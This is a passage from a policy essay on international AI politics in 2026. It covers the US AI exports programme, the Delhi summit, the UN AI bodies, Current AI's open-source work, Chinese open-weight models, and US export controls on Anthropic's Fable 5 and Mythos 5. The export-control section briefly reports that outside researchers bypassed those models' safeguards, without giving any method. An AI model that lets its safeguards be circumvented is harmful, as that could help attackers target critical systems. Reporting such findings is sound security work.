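Supporters of the programme have a reasonable case. In a statement from the International Trade Administration, Under Secretary of Commerce William Kimmitt said it would support American jobs and help ensure that the next generation of AI infrastructure "is built on American technology, standards, and values". The first seller has a lasting advantage, because a government that has moved its records onto one supplier's system and trained its staff to use it will find it expensive to switch. If China offers a complete system with cheap credit while American firms offer separate parts, the buyer may take the Chinese system even if the American parts are better. A ministry with few engineers might well prefer one accountable seller. Commerce seems to have had such cases in mind. It told applicants that a proposal would generally be stronger where American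 help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern.

The programme can also be credited with sales that companies would have made without it. Microsoft and IBM have sold to foreign governments for decades. Commerce did not ask applicants to show that a deal depended on federal help, and the on-demand route invites companies to bring deals they have already found. Some of those deals may need a loan guarantee or a quick licence and others will need no help, but both kinds would look the same in a list of successes.

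It is also unclear how much the programme offers foreign governments. A buyer gets a shorter search and some assurance that the US government has vetted the seller, but no discount or guaranteed finance. Proposals may include training but do not have to, although Stinckwich and colleagues found that training matters more in less prepared countries. Buying an approved package also does not remove the risk that the US government will interrupt the service. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

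The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants the programme to succeed, has proposed remedies for several of these problems. For buyers worried about sovereignty, it suggests putting the infrastructure in their own country and using confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted even during processing. It also wants buyers to have the means to test American models themselves, a need that Stinckwich and colleagues saw with open models too, and wants the programme's diplomacy to focus on practical problems that a country needs to solve.

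IFP would drop the consortium requirement for American companies without foreign partners. The on-demand route partly does this by removing the need to cover all five layers. IFP also proposes benchmarks for the programme's success, which bear on whether the programme deserves credit for a deal. A useful benchmark would have to record whether talks with the buyer began before designation, and whether the licence or loan came sooner than it would have for an undesignated company. A total of contracts signed by the 19 anchor companies would be nearly meaningless, because they already sell so much.

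The November announcements do not show that the programme produced any sales. By early December 2026 the first consortia had held their status for less than three weeks, and governments rarely buy computer systems that quickly. The Qatar agreement, the most obvious candidate, had a separate origin, and Salesforce's British contract came before its designation. The 78 applications and 33 consortia indicate how much American companies want to take part, but there is no comparable figure yet for demand from the governments expected to buy.

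## The dispute in 2026: American technology or shared public goods

In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, promoted American AI directly to the governments that Washington hoped would buy it. He spoke at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the successor to the Paris meeting, and the White House published the text as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Vance had spent much of his time in Paris attacking regulation. Kratsios talked more about AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on, and argued that the quickest way to get it was to adopt American technology.

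### The case for buying American

Kratsios opened his speech by praising American AI companies and chips, and later turned to governance. He said that rules for AI "must be local" because they have to suit particular peoples, and he restated what he described as settled policy: "We totally reject global governance of AI." In his view, international efforts tend to be either symbolic or a sacrifice of self-determination. He complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and that a focus on speculative risks protects dominant companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy.

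Kratsios then argued that the AI stack is too complex for any country to build alone. He said a government that insisted on self-sufficiency would wait for years, probably fail, and fall behind in the meantime, so it should adopt the best available components now while its own companies develop theirs. He said American components were the best on performance, cost and security, and that more than three quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms lived outside the United States. He promised systems that would work with local languages and datasets, keep sensitive data inside the buyer's borders and avoid tying the buyer to one vendor. American companies could also build large data centres abroad, he said, which would belong to the buyer.

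Kratsios's claim about the stack is hard to dispute, and people who disagree with him on much else accept it, but his conclusion doesn't follow. A country that cannot build everything might buy from several suppliers, run free models on its own machines, or split the cost of a missing dataset with its neighbours. His account of international efforts also leaves out the kind that Current AI's founders proposed, such as a jointly funded archive of recorded speech, which is not symbolic and does not reduce a country's self-determination.

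Kratsios did not mention Current AI or argue against joint funding. He announced support for countries importing American systems, including a new World Bank fund, so he had no objection to a multilateral institution helping to pay for American AI.

### The Delhi Declaration and the United Nations

The United States signed the summit's closing text, the Delhi Declaration, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. It joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, the EU and every member of the G7, and therefore Britain, according to *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) from Brookings, a Washington think tank. Brookings noted that the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks and focuses on spreading the benefits of AI. It suggested that the administration might accept loose cooperation of this kind while rejecting binding rules and new international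 bodies.

That reading explains how the United States could sign in Delhi and still reject global governance, but not why it refused to sign in Paris, where the statement was also non-binding. The content of the Paris statement probably mattered more, since it backed the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and American officials have since attacked both.

The General Assembly set up the two bodies in August 2025, as recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. At the Security Council later that year, the United States spoke against global governance of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* called this a sharper break than Paris, where American officials "had not explicitly rejected global governance". It is therefore a mistake to attribute the later position to American officials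 in February 2025.

In February 2026 the General Assembly had to appoint the panel's 40 members, and the United States insisted on a recorded vote. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative, whom Newsday identified as Lauren Lovelace, called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She said the UN should keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technology. The charge fits the panel poorly, because its job is to summarise research in an annual report. When the panel presented its first report in July, its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

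The United States attended the first Global Dialogue anyway. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. This was close to the AI Action Plan's recommendation to argue for lighter rules inside such bodies rather than leave them.

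The Geneva meeting also gave some support to the idea of a commons. More than 1,500 written submissions preceded it, and governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposed that the Dialogue encourage "compute coalitions", groups of countries that pool computers and expertise. Such coalitions would not make rules for anyone. The paper cited Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa.

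It would also be small. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If all other countries pooled their machines on that list, they would have about a tenth of its computing power.

Britain did not side with the United States at the UN. It did not vote against the panel, and its delegate asked the members to agree and publish rules for handling evidence and disagreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham went further and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

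The compact concerns human control of AI, and nothing in that list involves jointly funding datasets or models. The compact does fit Britain's official complaint that the Paris statement was too vague on global governance and security. But Britain had a different prime minister in February 2025, so the compact is only modest evidence of what the government wanted then.

### What supporters of shared AI say

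Ayah Bdeir, who ran Mozilla's AI strategy before becoming chief executive of Current AI, argues that a technology this pervasive needs an option that no company owns. "There has to be a public alternative," she said in an interview quoted by The Next Web, comparing it to the World Wide Web, which is free and available to anyone. She also objects to the way companies adapt AI to local languages, as American AI promises to do. She said they build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context", and that for some Indigenous languages, missionaries' Bible translations became training data before the communities had agreed.

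Kratsios treats language as something a buyer can add to an American model by training it further on local text, but Bdeir asks who had the right to hand over that text. A purchase contract between a ministry and a software company would not settle that question, even if the resulting model were very good.

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of Current AI's core partners, makes a related argument that democratic values and care for the environment become part of AI systems when communities help to design and govern them. Its head, Vilas Dhar, discussed how to fund "AI for all" in the Brookings podcast *Who decides the future of AI?* (2026). In 2025 the foundation made $75.8 million of grants for AI with a public purpose, including open-source tools for modelling carbon in the ocean. If the foundation is right, a cheap and reliable American system would still lack what community participation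 adds. But a health minister with a backlog of unread scans may reasonably think that getting a working system is more urgent.

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, wants to design an open AI stack and help countries other than the United States and China coordinate. One of its co-founders comes from the Future of Life Institute. The institute supports open, shared AI, but it had urged governments not to sign the Paris statement, which it considered too weak.

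The reply closest to Kratsios's own reasoning is a joint report by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Like him, the researchers think most countries cannot build a fully national stack. They recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government first identifies who supplies each part of its AI. It then chooses the dependencies it can realistically reduce, spreads its purchases across suppliers, and writes technical standards into its contracts so that it can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The researchers cite India, which is using its existing digital public services to support AI in 22 languages without trying to build everything itself.

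Managed interdependence leaves plenty of room for American products. (Brookings discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among its donors.) The approach differs from Kratsios's advice mainly in planning for the risk that a supplier cuts off service, which became real within four months.

### "They build it; it's yours"

On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic, the maker of Claude. His letter placed export controls on its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, everywhere outside the United States and for all foreign persons inside it. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). But Anthropic said that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards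 on Fable 5 (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), the United States had previously applied export controls to the chips that train AI models, but never to a model itself.

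The order lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026). Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July. The government at first cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations, and Anthropic said it would work with officials to widen access to other partners at home and abroad. Foreign users of Mythos therefore still had to wait after the controls formally ended.

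How badly this damages Kratsios's promise depends on what a country has bought. His promise was about infrastructure, where it holds up fairly well. Suppose a health ministry owns a data centre that an American company built. The June order would have left its machines running, although the ministry might later need an American licence to replace the chips. If the ministry instead sends its X-rays to a model on the developer's servers, it has only a contract, and the service stops when the developer or Washington ends access, as happened in June. Encryption, which Kratsios offered as protection, keeps the scans secret but does not prevent the loss of access.

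Downloading the weights gives the ministry the most control, because a copy on its own hardware keeps working whatever the developer or any government decides. The ministry then has to pay for computing, employ people who can maintain the system, and accept that the model will become outdated. Kratsios recommended American open-source models in the same speech, and a package built on one of them could largely fulfil his promise. But the most advanced American models are mostly available only as hosted services.

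The administration had a serious reason for acting, because a model that is good at finding security flaws could help attackers break into banks or power grids if its safeguards fail. Graylin and Rosenwasser grant this, even though they think the controls were a mistake. Open weights also carry a risk, because nobody can recall them after someone discovers a danger. A White House spokesman defended the order as part of an effort to "balance" innovation and national security.

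Even so, some of the sharpest criticism came from people sympathetic to the administration. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the strategy behind the exports programme was evidently "no longer relevant" to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). The R Street Institute, which had praised Vance's Paris speech, warned that Washington had signalled that it was willing to cut off American models at any time without giving reasons in advance. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, was calmer, telling Axios that the episode could prove a one-off, though companies would need backup plans in case a layer of their package disappeared.

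Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, compared the cutoff with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which he dealt with as acting commerce secretary. The Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards, but the EU's highest court still struck down two agreements on transatlantic data transfers, so distrust can outlast the measure that caused it. Henna Virkkunen, the EU official responsible for technological sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call". Kerry also reported that 46 countries are putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, but many of these must have been under way before June, so the number is weak evidence of the cutoff's effect.

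American sellers still seem interested, since the exports programme received 78 applications by its 30 June deadline. Buyers were more uneasy. At a July discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants said that many members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain coalition, wanted reassurance about continued access to frontier models. Lutnick had already suggested at the G7 summit in June that "trusted partners" might get privileged access. CEPA, another Washington think tank, observed that this would make access to American AI a privilege. Some allies would find that reassuring, but it offers much less than the ownership implied by "it's yours".

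### Chinese models as a third option

The day after the June order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model under a licence that allows almost any use, and promoted it as AI without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba develops. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe both releases as responses to Washington. The timing and marketing may well have been, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train, so the work had started long before the order.

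Demand for Chinese models had also been growing. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are developers who compare models, so this overstates the Chinese share of AI use in general. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Qwen, which is better evidence of demand among governments.

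Such models complicate Vance's warning about authoritarian suppliers. A government that runs Qwen on its own servers can keep using it without Beijing's permission, whereas a customer of a hosted American model can be cut off. But the government has to trust training choices it had no part in, a worry Kratsios appealed to when he promised AI "without embedded political orthodoxies". It also has no right to the next version, and participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases and partial openness under commercial pressure.

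They also thought that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity through free models than through diplomacy. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization, but no Western country and few African ones took part.

The Chinese models help supporters of a commons but also complicate their case. Rio could adapt a strong model to its own needs without first raising the money to train one. But if companies keep giving away models of that quality, a foundation with $400 million will have to explain what it adds.

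### Current AI's record and the problem of scale

By July 2026, Current AI had worked with the Indian government's language unit to make Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection, and had published the design for others to build on. That month in Geneva, it launched an open-source chatbot called Alpha Chat. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face and the MIT Media Lab, had assembled the chatbot in seven weeks from parts such as a model, safety tools and computing power. Current AI had also agreed with the Japanese company Sakana AI to build open technology for Japanese and for communities that the large models serve poorly.

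Another product is a catalogue, whose first version describes 421 open-source products from 228 organisations: 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects (Willison, 2026, *Open Source AI Gap Map*). The low number of datasets is consistent with the founders' view that data is the scarce ingredient, although a count doesn't measure their quality or size.

Current AI started slowly, awarding its first grants in June 2026, some 16 months after its launch, although Commerce took about as long to get from the executive order to its first 33 consortia. The grants were also small, totalling $3.2 million for four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. That is 0.8% of the $400 million in commitments, though it excludes the foundation's spending on staff and products such as Alpha Chat. In 2025, the McGovern foundation alone gave away more than 20 times the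 value of these grants.

One of those grants pays for offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory in the Amazon. Other groups may be able to reuse the tools, but the data is deliberately closed to outsiders. Bdeir acknowledges that no grantee has fully worked out who should own such data. Current AI's supporters want both to respect communities' consent and to give everyone free access, and those aims conflict in this project.

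Critics can object more simply that the sums are tiny. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, or roughly $740 billion in total. Current AI's $400 million is about 0.05% of that, or less than five hours of the four companies' spending. The foundation's target of $2.5 billion, which it expects to take five years to reach, would be about 0.3%.

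When The Next Web's reporter asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied, "Scale is not always the measure." Her argument is a good one for datasets and tools. The four grants average $800,000, and one of them is paying for data in more than 50 African languages. Recording and labelling speech takes people who know the language, and a company can't get them by spending another billion dollars on chips. Any developer can train on the dataset once it exists, including the four companies.

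The reply works less well for Current AI's larger ambitions. In the launch release from Current AI (2025), President Macron promised partners access to computing power as well as data, and Bdeir now wants an open stack from chips to applications. Alpha Chat was built quickly because other organisations contributed a model and the computers to run it. Bdeir's comparison with the web is weakest here because a chatbot's computing bill grows with its number of users.
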